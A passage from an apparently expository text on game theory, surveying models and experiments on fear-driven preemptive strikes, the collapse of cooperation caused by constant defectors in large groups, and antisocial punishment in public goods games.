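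The same condition, with 10 in place of d, gives the 20% threshold in the 10-point example. The example has a threshold because no ordinary player has a cost below 2. If ordinary costs were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the share of ordinary players willing to strike would equal p, and the chance of a strike would have to satisfy p = ε + (1 − ε)p. For any ε above zero, the only solution is p = 1. Even one aggressor in a thousand would be enough to make a strike certain, because some ordinary players would be almost indifferent to begin with, and others would be only slightly less nervous than those players.

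This extreme result depends on people following a long chain of reasoning about one another, and on enough of them being willing to strike at the slightest risk. Baliga and Sjöström show that the contagion stops if low-cost types are rare enough, or if each side knows the other's costs fairly precisely. The contagion also can't start if one side's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that player A has a high cost and will strike only if an attack is likely. The ordinary types of player B then have no reason to fear A, so they wait. Only B's aggressive types strike, and if they are rare, A can safely wait as well.

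### Can talk restore trust?

Players who can't prove what they are like may still be able to convey some information by talking. But every type, peaceful or aggressive, wants the other side to stay unarmed, so if a peaceful message had that effect, everyone would send it and it would reveal nothing. Baliga and Sjöström nonetheless find an equilibrium in which messages carry information, because types differ in how much they want to know what the other side will do.

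Each player sends either a conciliatory message, "dove", or an aggressive one, "hawk". Normal types, which have high costs, say dove, and so do the very tough types, including those that always arm. The fairly tough types in between say hawk. If both say hawk, neither arms, since each has shown it is not among the toughest. If the messages differ, both arm. If both say dove, the normal types stay unarmed and the very tough types arm.

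No type gains by sending a different message. A normal type that said hawk would end up in more arms races. A very tough type poses as a dove because that gives it the best chance of facing an unarmed opponent. A fairly tough type mainly wants to match the other's action, and by saying hawk it learns exactly what the other will do.

The messages prevent the contagion by removing the fairly tough types from the group that says dove. Those types would otherwise have spread fear from the aggressors to everyone else. When μ is small enough, almost all players are normal, and the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero.

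Some players are still aggressors, and they lie about their intentions. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935, as an example of an insincere dove. A normal player who meets such a partner suffers the full loss d. The equilibrium survives because these meetings are rare. Talk helps ordinary players deal with their fear of aggressors, but it doesn't protect them from an actual one. Talk also fails when striking first brings such a large advantage that most players would attack a peaceful opponent.

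Talk also does little to prevent false alarms. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about an adversary's aims from imperfect observation of its actions. An example of the second is a low-level Athenian commander acting more aggressively than Athens' leaders wanted. A sincere message can address the first problem, but it can't stop an accident or a faulty warning system from looking like an attack.

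### First-strike experiments

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people attack out of fear. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round a player could pay to deactivate the other, but gained no money by doing so. The deactivated player lost all earnings so far, earned much less afterwards and could not strike back.

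When only one player had this power, nobody used it. When both had it, the destruction rate was 77.8%, according to Jeon and Mago, and most of the destruction happened in the first round. Abbink and de Haan conclude that pure nastiness was absent but that players strongly feared it.

Pairs that had a peaceful first round were much less likely to destroy each other later. The 10-point example suggests that this is because a partner who always strikes would already have done so, and because a peaceful start makes each player less afraid. But a malicious player may be waiting until the partner has more to lose.

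*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) used a simpler, one-round game. According to a later paper's description of the design, two players each received 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept everything. About half of the players pressed, almost all of them within the first second. When only one player had a button, 1 person out of 26 pressed it.

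In a thesis on the same game, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic writes that players had "no reasonable expectation" of the other wanting to attack. Few players did want to, but an opponent who strikes out of fear is as dangerous as one who strikes out of spite. If opponents who strike do so at once, and both players are equally fast, a self-interested player does better by striking when the chance of attack is above 2k/(D + k), where k is the striker's cost and D is the victim's loss. That threshold is 18% in this game. About 50% of players struck, and at that rate striking was worth 1,175 yen on average and waiting 1,000. If only 4% had struck, waiting would have been worth about 80 yen more.

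Two later experiments used different stakes. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) compared individuals with groups of three, and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reduced the victim's loss to half the starting money. The table gives the results for one individual against another, with the break-even chance calculated from the formula above.

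| Experiment | Starting money | Striker's cost | Victim's loss | Break-even chance of attack | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | 1,500 yen | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | About 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues (2016) | 500 yen | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues (2017) | 1,000 yen | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the first experiment, enough people struck to justify the fear of being struck, but in the last, so few did that waiting paid more. The 50% figure is rough because it comes from only 32 people. In a second study with 132 people, about 30% struck, still above the break-even point. Smaller losses may make people less afraid, as the 2017 paper suggests, but three experiments can't establish that, and the middle row doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

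Attack rates can also depend on who faces whom. In the 2016 experiment, groups of three facing one individual attacked about twice as often as individuals facing each other. In the 2017 experiment, the researchers divided students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the same share, 19.3%, struck whether the partner came from their own group or the other one.

Nationality had more effect than taste in paintings. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, had American, Chinese and Japanese students play a version of the game in which the victim lost everything. The Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and the Americans more often than they struck their compatriots. Students who saw their country's relations with another as competitive also struck players from that country more often. In a second study, American adults watched real television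 interviews with experts. Those who saw economic ties with China presented more positively struck Chinese players less often but treated Japanese players no differently. Information about a partner's likely motives can evidently change behavior when the payoffs stay the same.

### Were the strikers only afraid?

A strike made out of fear looks the same as one made out of spite, so researchers have also asked players about their feelings. In the 2017 experiment, players who struck had worried more about being attacked than those who did not (5.5 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Players also rated how satisfied they would be with peace and with a successful strike. Only 5 of the 176 rated the strike higher, and Mifune and colleagues conclude that very few people had acted out of spite.

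That count is probably too low. A successful strike cost the striker 100 yen and the victim 500, so anyone equally satisfied with both outcomes had an α of 0.2. Another 14 people reported equal satisfaction. Together the two groups make up 11% of all players and half of the 34 who struck. These figures don't prove that half of the strikers were spiteful, because ratings are imprecise and people may adjust them to fit what they have just done.

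Another measure is how often people attack a harmless partner, and the rate varies widely. It was near zero in the two original experiments, but Liu, Song and Li (2022) found a much higher rate among Chinese students in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*. Each player had 150 coins, and pressing a button cost 10 coins and took 100 from the partner. When the partner had no button, 32.4% struck, compared with 56.5% when both had buttons.

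Some of the 32.4% of players who attacked a harmless stranger may have pressed the button for protection they didn't need, which would make the figure less alarming. The instructions told players to protect their capital and described the button as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss. When the partner could also attack, 56.5% of players struck. Both groups read similar instructions, so the difference is still good evidence that a partner's ability to attack increases strikes.

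### Retaliation and defense

Reciprocity gives no protection in these games because a strike ends the victim's ability to respond. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, partly restored that ability. Their players earned money for 12 rounds and could buy one weapon per round. A player with more weapons could safely disable the other. If both had the same number, a strike disabled both, and a player who struck with fewer weapons disabled only themselves.

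Strikes became far more common when one player began with a head start of half a weapon, so that the two could never be equal. They were much rarer when players couldn't see each other's arsenals, because an attacker might then face someone stronger, but hiding the arsenals did not significantly reduce spending on weapons. Giving the players a chance to trade also made strikes less likely. Equal arsenals, hidden arsenals and trade all discourage strikes by making an attack worse for the attacker. They should restrain frightened players and most spiteful ones, but a malicious player with an equal arsenal could still choose to destroy both sides.

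A purely defensive option can keep fear from turning ordinary players into attackers. In the 10-point example with ε at 25%, everybody ends up striking. The result changes if players can also choose a shield, which has the same personal cost as a strike and protects its owner without harming the other player. Ordinary players who are afraid can then shield themselves instead of attacking, so only the original aggressors strike and the chance of meeting a striker stays at 25%. Only players with costs below 2.5 use a shield. The others wait, and ordinary players average about 7.5 points instead of 4.

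Experimenters have offered players something close to such a shield. Jeon and Mago report that most of the strikers in an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues switched to a defense when they could. Jing and colleagues gave strikers the same option and also concluded that most strikes were defensive.

Liu and colleagues report the most complete figures. After the first game, their students played again with an added blue button, which took 10 coins from each player and prevented any further attack. When both players could attack, the share who did so fell from 56.5% to 13.0%, while 46.4% pressed the blue button and 40.6% waited. The students had already played once, so experience may account for part of the change.

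Striking and defending cost the same and gave the same protection, so nobody who understood the rules needed to strike to be safe. The 13% who still struck are therefore more likely to have been spiteful than those who struck in the first game, though some of them may have been confused. Among students whose partner could not attack, 11.3% still paid for the defense, and 16.9% struck.

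## How many unconditional defectors does it take to end cooperation in a large group?

A tit-for-tat player loses only one point to a partner who always defects, because the two meet repeatedly and the tit-for-tat player stops cooperating after the first defection. In a large group of strangers, players don't know whether they have met their current partner before, so they can't direct retaliation at whoever defected. Self-interested players can still cooperate in such a group, but only by threatening to punish everyone, and a few constant defectors are enough to make that threat ineffective.

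### How one defection spreads

Suppose the members of a group pair off at random in every round and play the prisoner's dilemma. They see what their partner does but not who it is. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that self-interested players can still cooperate by using contagion strategies. Under these strategies, each player cooperates until someone defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone.

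If one player in a group of 100 defects, that player's partner starts defecting in the next round. The number of defectors then doubles each round until defectors begin to meet one another, which slows the growth. Nobody cooperates after about ten rounds, or about 24 rounds in a group of a million.

The player who starts this earns 5 points instead of 3 for a while, then 1 instead of 3 forever. With our usual payoffs, starting it is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.89 in a group of 100, or 0.97 in a group of a million. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains that the patience required rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the group's size.

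The threat also has to be believable. A player who has just seen a defection is supposed to defect in turn, but a patient player may prefer to keep cooperating for a few rounds to slow the collapse, especially if the temptation to defect is small. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder. Everyone starts cooperating again when a public random signal appears, which happens just often enough that a player who has seen no defection is indifferent between cooperating and starting the contagion. A player who has seen one then prefers to defect, because others are already defecting.

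These restarts also let the group survive occasional mistakes. If each collapse lasts 50 rounds and someone makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, the group loses about 5% of its cooperation. In a group a hundred times larger whose members are just as careful, someone would make a mistake every ten rounds and the group would hardly ever cooperate. Ellison's result holds when mistakes become rare in a group of fixed size, but Wolitzky points out that it doesn't hold when the group grows and each member's error rate stays the same.

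### A single constant defector

A constant defector does more damage to cooperation than a player who makes mistakes, because every attempt to restart cooperation fails immediately. Self-interested players who know a constant defector is present have no reason to cooperate even at the start, because the collapse that was supposed to deter them from defecting will happen anyway. In the group of 100, a second defector brings the collapse forward by only about one round. A player who defects from the beginning ends up about 8 points ahead of one who follows the contagion strategy.

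Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Ellison's warning that in large populations the assumption that everyone is rational may be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible". Ellison was discussing only contagion strategies, which left open whether another arrangement could tolerate a few defectors, perhaps by reacting only when their number exceeded a limit. In their 2020 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no arrangement can do this in large groups.

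### Why nobody notices an imitator

In the model, each player is either self-interested or a "bad type", a commitment type that always defects. Nobody knows how many bad types there are. The game is anonymous, meaning a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many other players take each action.

If a self-interested player defects in every round alongside n bad types, the group behaves exactly as it would with n + 1 bad types. The other players can detect the imitation only to the extent that n + 1 defectors would surprise them more than n. A player who cooperated at first and switched later might stand out, so the argument uses one who defects from the start.

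Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how easily the group could detect the imitator. A test such as "are there more than 100 defectors?" may give a positive result more often with the imitator than without. The detectability of the imitation, Δ, is the largest such difference that any test can achieve. The distribution of bad types is smooth if Δ goes to zero as the group grows. This happens, for example, if each player independently has the same fixed chance of being bad, however small.

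The rest of the proof compares payoffs, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. In equilibrium, a self-interested player must do at least as well as an imitator would. An imitator does almost as well as a real bad type, with a shortfall of at most Δ. So the average payoffs satisfy

self-interested payoff ≥ bad type's payoff − Δ.

The second step uses a property that Sugaya and Wolitzky call pairwise dominance. An action is pairwise dominant if anyone who takes it earns more than anyone who doesn't, by at least some amount c, whatever the rest of the group does. Defection has this property in the anonymous prisoner's dilemma. With our payoffs it brings an extra 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so in a large group c is 1 point out of 5, or 0.2. If self-interested players cooperate in a fraction f of rounds, then

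bad type's payoff ≥ self-interested payoff + c × f.

The two inequalities fit together only if c × f is no greater than Δ. A small correction for the case with no bad types at all gives the final limit:

f ≤ Δ × (1 + c)/c.

With c = 0.2, self-interested players can cooperate in at most a fraction 6Δ of the rounds, with later rounds discounted as usual. As the group grows and Δ shrinks toward zero, cooperation disappears.

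This limit doesn't depend on the discount factor δ, so patience doesn't help. Better information doesn't help either, because even players who saw every move couldn't treat a known defector differently from anyone else under the rules of an anonymous game.

### How many is too many?

Detectability depends on the expected number of bad types, not on their share of the population. The table gives the limit for our payoffs in very large groups where each member is bad independently of the others.

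| Expected number of constant defectors | Detectability Δ | Most that self-interested players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | No limit from the theorem |
| 10 | 0.13 | 75% of rounds |
| 100 | 0.04 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 2.4% |

With one expected bad type, the best test for an imitator is whether anyone defects. At least one player defects 63% of the time without an imitator and 100% of the time with one, a difference of 37 percentage points. With 100 expected bad types, more than 100 players defect about 47% of the time without an imitator and 51% of the time with one. A group that punished everyone whenever it counted more than 100 defectors would do so about half the time, almost regardless of what any one player did.

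The 0.37 is not a player's chance of getting caught, and the 0.04 does not mean that people cooperate 4% of the time. In the first row, six times 0.37 is more than 100%, so the theorem does not settle whether a large group can cooperate when it expects one bad type. Other payoffs would not change this, because (1 + c)/c is above 3 in every prisoner's dilemma with many players. The lower rows give upper limits on cooperation, and actual cooperation could be well below them. In the row for 100 defectors, players average at most about 1.7 points a round, compared with 3 under full cooperation and 1 under mutual defection.

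A share of bad types too small to threaten cooperation in a village can therefore end it in a city. If one person in a thousand always defects, a group of 1,000 expects one defector and a group of a million expects 1,000. In an early draft of *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suggested that communities might avoid this problem by splitting into smaller groups, although people would then miss out on trade with outsiders. If the million split into groups of 100, about 90% of the groups would contain no bad types.

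### What if the number is known?

The theorem depends on uncertainty about the number of bad types. Suppose everyone knows that exactly three people in a group of 100 always defect, but nobody knows which three, and the group learns after each round how many players defected. The other 97 could agree to cooperate as long as the count is three and to defect forever once it reaches four. The group would then always detect that someone was imitating a bad type, and the agreement would hold with δ as low as about 0.51, so the three constant defectors would do little harm.

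Sugaya and Wolitzky give a similar example in which everyone knows that the number of bad types is even, and they call it "rather artificial". Real groups rarely know the exact number, so this exception probably has little practical importance. The theorem also allows for correlation, so one member being bad can make others more likely to be bad, as long as the total number of bad types stays unpredictable enough.

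The theorem requires that all sets of players of the same size are equally likely to be bad. If two sisters are always of the same type, and one defects while the other cooperates, the group knows that the first is an imitator. A group that knows who resembles whom can therefore learn more from a defection than it could by counting alone.

The theorem also applies when matching isn't perfectly random. With our payoffs, some pairs can meet up to about 1.4 times as often as others. Beyond that ratio, a cooperator who mostly meets other cooperators might do better than a defector who doesn't.

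In a large anonymous group with a smooth distribution of constant defectors, adding other fixed types, such as players who can only play tit for tat, doesn't give self-interested players a reason to cooperate.

Bad types can undermine cooperation without wanting to hurt anyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their method to a market in which many firms try to keep output low and prices high. A bad type is a firm that doesn't realize the others are colluding and produces the competitive amount. As the number of firms grows, the industry's total profit goes to zero.

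### Rewards and fines

Most real groups can treat their members differently. A village may know who failed to repair the well and can refuse to help that person. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) studies groups like this, where players are identifiable and others can reward or punish them individually. Cooperation still fails in large groups if the bad action is population dominant, which means that anyone who takes it earns more than the group's average, by at least a fixed amount c times the share of members who act differently.

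This can happen with a public good even when the group can pay people to contribute. Suppose each contribution costs the contributor 10 points and gives each of the other 99 members 0.3 points. If 90 people contribute, a member who contributes nothing and pays nobody gets 27 points, while contributors average 16.7. Contributors can reward one another, but this only moves points among them, so their average stays the same, or drops slightly if transfers have a cost. As before, free riders do better than average and nobody can tell an imitator from a real bad type, so self-interested members stop contributing and paying.

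Involuntary fines change this. If the group can take 15 points from each person who doesn't contribute, a free rider ends up with 12, and a self-interested member does better by contributing than by imitating the bad types, who still contribute nothing. This solution assumes that whoever can impose fines uses them only against free riders.

Voluntary rewards can also work if they come from someone the members can rely on. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a group of workers and a separate group of payers. If each payer might be a type that never pays, payers in large groups almost always refuse to pay and workers almost always shirk. A single payer who has enough money, and whom everyone knows to be self-interested, can induce all the workers who are not bad types to work. The payer keeps paying because the workers would otherwise stop working.

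Shunning works only if the defector doesn't get too much from other people's cooperation. Suppose a favor costs the helper 1 point, gives the recipient 5, and benefits every bystander. A person whom everyone refuses to help still gets the bystander's benefit from every favor. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such a person does better than average if that benefit is more than half the difference between the recipient's benefit and the helper's cost, which is 2 points here. Above that level, cooperation fails in large groups, but below it, patient players who can see everyone's actions can cooperate.

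When cooperation is possible in the second case, the self-interested players can identify themselves by cooperating in the first round. They then cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. A player who pretended to be a bad type would lose the benefits of the cooperating group, a penalty that was not possible in the anonymous game.

### Partners who know each other but rarely meet

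In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with known partners, defection is not population dominant, because everyone can defect against a known defector and still cooperate with everyone else. In the simplest arrangement, self-interested players use grim trigger separately with each partner. Each player then loses one point the first time they meet each constant defector, and the number of defectors doesn't affect cooperation among the rest.

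Cooperation is hard to sustain in a large group because any two people rarely meet. A player who betrays a partner gains 2 extra points now but loses 2 points at every later meeting with that partner. With N players, each pair meets once in N − 1 rounds on average, so cooperation requires δ to be at least 1 − 1/N. This minimum is 0.99 in a group of 100 and 0.999999 in a group of a million.

If players are less patient than that, other people have to punish on the victim's behalf, and they need to know whom to punish. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that players who can't communicate don't learn this fast enough. In each round, a player learns only whether their current partner cooperated. Keeping track of N people takes a number of these observations proportional to N, and by the time the group has made them, the punishment is too far in the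 future to deter anyone. Cooperation therefore disappears when the group is much larger than 1/(1 − δ).

Gossip solves this problem by making only the culprit suffer. Before each game, the two partners exchange blacklists of people who have defected against a self-interested player. Each adds the other's names to their own list and defects against anyone on it. A name spreads the way contagion does, reaching almost everyone in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the group's size, even if the culprit never mentions it.

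This simple version is only approximately an equilibrium. In the unlikely case that nearly everyone turns out to be bad, the last two self-interested players would meet so rarely that they would do better to betray each other. Worry about this case can spread, because each player must also consider what the others believe. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's more complicated version, players cooperate only after learning that enough of the group is self-interested, which avoids this problem. In both versions, the messages must be detailed enough to describe the reputations of a sizeable fraction of the group.

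### Records of past behavior

In an online market, new partners can look up a player's record instead of relying on gossip. Kandori proved that labels such as a reputation or a license can support any mutually beneficial outcome, as long as the community updates them systematically. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) later studied a model in which players see some of a partner's past actions and a few players are committed to fixed strategies. They found that the committed players undermined earlier ways of sustaining cooperation, but that a new combination of strategies could sustain it.

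Bad types can even help here, because a past defection then suggests that the partner will defect again. This is useful if players gain more by defecting against someone who will probably defect, since they then have good reason to punish a bad record and cooperate with a good one. In the game used here, however, players gain more by defecting against a cooperator, so they are most tempted to defect against people with good records. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Heller and Mohlin's result that cooperation is impossible in games of this kind when there are bad types.

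Other models are more favorable to cooperation. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Dilmé, 2014) found a way to sustain it even when some agents never cooperate. Agents in the model interact in pairs, where one needs help to avoid a loss and the other can provide it by taking a smaller loss.

Records also lose much of their value if people can edit them. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied anonymous players who can add or remove signals in their own records. Those who expect to stay in the game long enough almost never cooperate, whereas in the standard theory a longer future makes cooperation easier.

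### Malicious agents that adapt

Unlike the bad types in these theorems, a malicious agent can choose its moves carefully. In a large anonymous group it could do little additional damage, because constant defectors have already brought everyone close to the minmax payoff. It could do much more damage in groups that sustain cooperation despite constant defectors.

In the group that expects exactly three defectors, a single malicious player among the other 97 can end cooperation by defecting once. This raises the count to four and sets off permanent mutual defection, so each self-interested player then loses about 1.9 points a round. Ellison's restarts would limit the damage from a single defection, but a malicious player could defect again after each restart.

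Agents are better protected when they know their partners. If they apply grim trigger to each partner separately, a malicious player can betray each of them only once before that agent stops cooperating with it. Waiting doesn't increase the harm in the prisoner's dilemma, because a betrayal does the same damage whenever it comes and the victim benefits from the cooperation beforehand. Waiting could increase the harm if the malicious player needed a good reputation to gain access to something valuable.

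Gossip gives a malicious agent a new way to do harm, by spreading false accusations. In the simple blacklist scheme, players add every name they hear without checking it. One liar in a group of 100 could put all the others on the list. Within about ten rounds everyone would be defecting against everyone, which is the collective punishment the scheme was supposed to replace.

Sugaya and Wolitzky exclude this attack by assumption. Their bad types never cooperate, but they talk strategically to get others to cooperate with them. The paper describes them as "uncooperative and selfish, but not malevolent", and notes that the results would be harder to prove for players who wanted to minimize everyone else's payoff. It leaves open what happens when some people report dishonestly or maliciously.

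The more complicated scheme has a partial defense. Each piece of news includes the names of everyone who has passed it on, so players can rely on reports about a person that never went through that person. Both partners in a meeting also see what happened, so neither can successfully lie about it alone. But the proof considers only one dishonest player at a time, so it doesn't cover two malicious players who confirm each other's lies.

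## When do spiteful agents turn punishment against cooperators?

Fines can keep people contributing to a common project, as long as they fall only on free riders. When there is no official to impose fines, members have to fine one another, and any member can then fine people who contribute.

### Why punishment seemed to rescue cooperation

Economists study this with the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common project. In the usual version, four people start with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything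 ends up with 44 tokens, and the others have 24 each.

Reciprocity works poorly here, because a member who stops contributing in response to a free rider hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider. Contributions usually start at around half of the money and fall toward zero over ten rounds. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) added a second stage to each round, in which members saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. This should change nothing if players are self-interested, because nobody would pay to punish in the last round and, reasoning backward, nobody would in any earlier round.

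The students punished anyway. In groups that stayed together, average contributions rose from 7.5 tokens without punishment to 17.0 with it. In the final round with punishment, 82.5% contributed all their tokens, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Even when groups changed every round, so punishers could hardly expect to benefit, average contributions rose from 3.7 to 11.5.

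Free riders received most of the punishment. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, which makes a threat believable even when carrying it out brings no reward. Under the folk theorem, punishers need further threats or rewards to keep punishing, but anger seemed to make these incentives unnecessary.

### One round with an antisocial punisher

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) defines antisocial punishment as paying to punish someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. In the paper's version of the game, each deduction point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target.

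Suppose Ben and Cara each contribute all 20 tokens, Dan contributes nothing, and Ann is choosing whether to contribute all 20 or nothing. Ben and Cara each assign 3 points to anyone who contributes nothing, and Ann punishes nobody. Her earnings depend on whether Dan assigns 3 points to each contributor.

| Ann's choice | No punishment | Ben and Cara punish free riders | Dan also punishes contributors |
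|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute 20 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Contribute 0 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

Contributing 20 tokens costs Ann 12 after she gets her share back, the same as 4 deduction points would. She therefore gains by contributing only if it saves her more than 4 points, or 0.2 points per token. When only Ben and Cara punish, she ends up 6 tokens better off by contributing. Each point that Dan assigns to contributors cancels one that Ben and Cara assign to free riders. When he punishes too, contributing leaves her 3 tokens worse off.

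Dan pays 1 token for every 3 he destroys, which is worthwhile for a player with a spite weight α above 1/3. A malicious player could destroy much more. If the other three players contribute everything, they have 24 tokens each and the malicious player has 44. Assigning 8 points to each of them would cost 24 tokens and wipe out everything they had earned.

Peer punishment also lowers the minmax payoff from 20 tokens to zero, because a single opponent can wipe out all 20 by spending 7.

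### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds in each condition, and nobody learned who had punished them. When players could punish each other, they contributed an average of 29% of their tokens in Athens and 90% in Boston, the lowest and highest of the cities. The table shows average contributions in eight of the cities, out of 20 tokens.

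| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed twice as much as students in Melbourne when nobody could punish, but much less than the Melbourne students when punishment was allowed. So a general reluctance to cooperate can't explain the differences between cities. In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish had no statistically significant effect on contributions.

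The cities differed only a little in how heavily people punished free riders, but greatly in antisocial punishment. Where antisocial punishment was more common, contributions were lower, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (at −1, the two rankings would be exact opposites). Punishing low contributors also did less to raise their contributions in those cities, with a rank correlation of −0.87. This may be because, as in Ann's case, a low contributor has little reason to give more if contributors get punished too. Herrmann and colleagues add that people in some cities may feel less ashamed when others punish them.

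These correlations don't establish that antisocial punishment caused the low contributions, because cities whose students contributed little in the first round, before anyone had punished, went on to have more antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compared groups with the same first-round contributions. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment went with about 2.2 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds, or 1.3 fewer after accounting for differences between cities. Each additional point of punishment for free riders went with only about half a token more.

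*Who punishes* (Andrews, 2024) reanalyzed the data using people's absolute contributions instead of their contributions relative to the punisher's. In most cities, each extra token a person contributed reduced the punishment they received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens. In Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relationship. If these figures apply to each of the three possible punishers, contributing one more token reduces total deductions by 0.15 to 0.30 points, which is close to the 0.2 needed to break even. So even in cities where punishment raised contributions, a self-interested member may have had little to gain by contributing.

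### Is it spite or revenge?

Herrmann and colleagues think revenge probably explains antisocial punishment in most cities. Low contributors who are punished may suspect the high contributors and retaliate in the next round. In the pooled data from all cities, people who had just received more punishment assigned more antisocial punishment.

*Punishment Strategies across Societies*, a 2021 reanalysis, disputes this. Among the eight cities with high antisocial punishment, the link with earlier punishment was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. It was also significant in Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, but those cities had much less antisocial punishment to explain.

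The same paper describes a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some played in fixed groups, while others never met the same person twice and so couldn't take revenge on whoever had punished them. Students in the two conditions spent similar amounts punishing cooperators. Students who had just been punished did not punish cooperators more, which suggests that they were not taking out their anger on strangers.

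Pure spite doesn't fit the evidence very well either. A player with an α above 1/3 gains from every deduction point and would punish both free riders and cooperators. Such a player would also contribute nothing, since each token contributed costs the giver 0.6 and gives the others 1.2. About a third of the Haifa students punished both groups, but these students contributed roughly half of their money. Just 3% to 5% punished only cooperators.

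The reanalysis calls the two-way punishers "norm-keepers", because they seem to punish people for contributing more or less than they did themselves. They made up 55% of the students in Athens and 10% in Boston. The Athens figure is far higher than the share of people who pay to destroy a stranger's money in most one-shot experiments, even when it costs less to do so, although those experiments took place elsewhere.

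Herrmann and colleagues mention that people may also punish cooperators out of competitiveness, suspicion of generous people or resentment of do-gooders who make others look bad. Some punishers may want a fellow contributor to give even more. *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* argues that punishing cooperators can help sustain cooperation if conditional cooperators punish those who cooperate no matter what.

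Dan's motive doesn't change Ann's incentives, but it may change the remedy. A norm-keeper might accept high contributions once the whole group makes them, whereas a spiteful player would still want to punish.

### Counter-punishment and vendettas

In the 16 cities, people could only guess who had punished them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let participants punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than they did without punishment, even though most people free rode when there was no punishment.

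Targets retaliated against only about a quarter of punishments, so much of the damage must have come from the threat of retaliation. At the prices used in the 16 cities, a one-in-four chance of retaliation in kind would raise the expected cost of a deduction point from 1 token to 1.75.

Nikiforakis's 2004 draft of the study gives more detail on groups whose members changed every round. Average contributions in its three sessions with counter-punishment were 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 tokens, compared with 10.4 in a control session where punished players could not retaliate. Players used only 136 of 1,080 opportunities to punish.

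Communication can prevent the breakdown. Andrighetto and colleagues gave players fixed identifiers so that they could recognize one another across rounds. When these players could communicate, they contributed and earned more, whether or not counter-punishment was possible.

Retaliation can also escalate. In *Vendettas*, Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) studied a game in which two players start with some probability of winning a prize. As Sugden and Wang (2020) explain in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, the players take turns and can each seize a block of the other's probability, but part of every block is lost. The game ends when both players stop taking or nothing is left to take.

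Two-thirds of these games ended in the worst possible outcome. Players fought even when taking brought no immediate gain, and repeated play reduced the fighting only slightly. Those who reported more anger took more. Sugden and Wang calculate that a stable preference could explain this persistence only if players would give up at least one unit to take one from the rival (an α of 1 or more). Anger may therefore make people temporarily act as if they were far more spiteful than experiments with strangers suggest.

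Sugden and Wang also used the game to study unfair rules. Players first competed in a contest with either fair or biased rules, and then one began the game with nine lottery tickets and the other with three. Players took more from each other after a biased contest, even if they had benefited from the bias.

### Can punishment and cooperation evolve together?

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common through inheritance or imitation, while mutation or experimentation introduces new ones. In many of these models, punishment helped cooperation evolve, but in most of them only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished.

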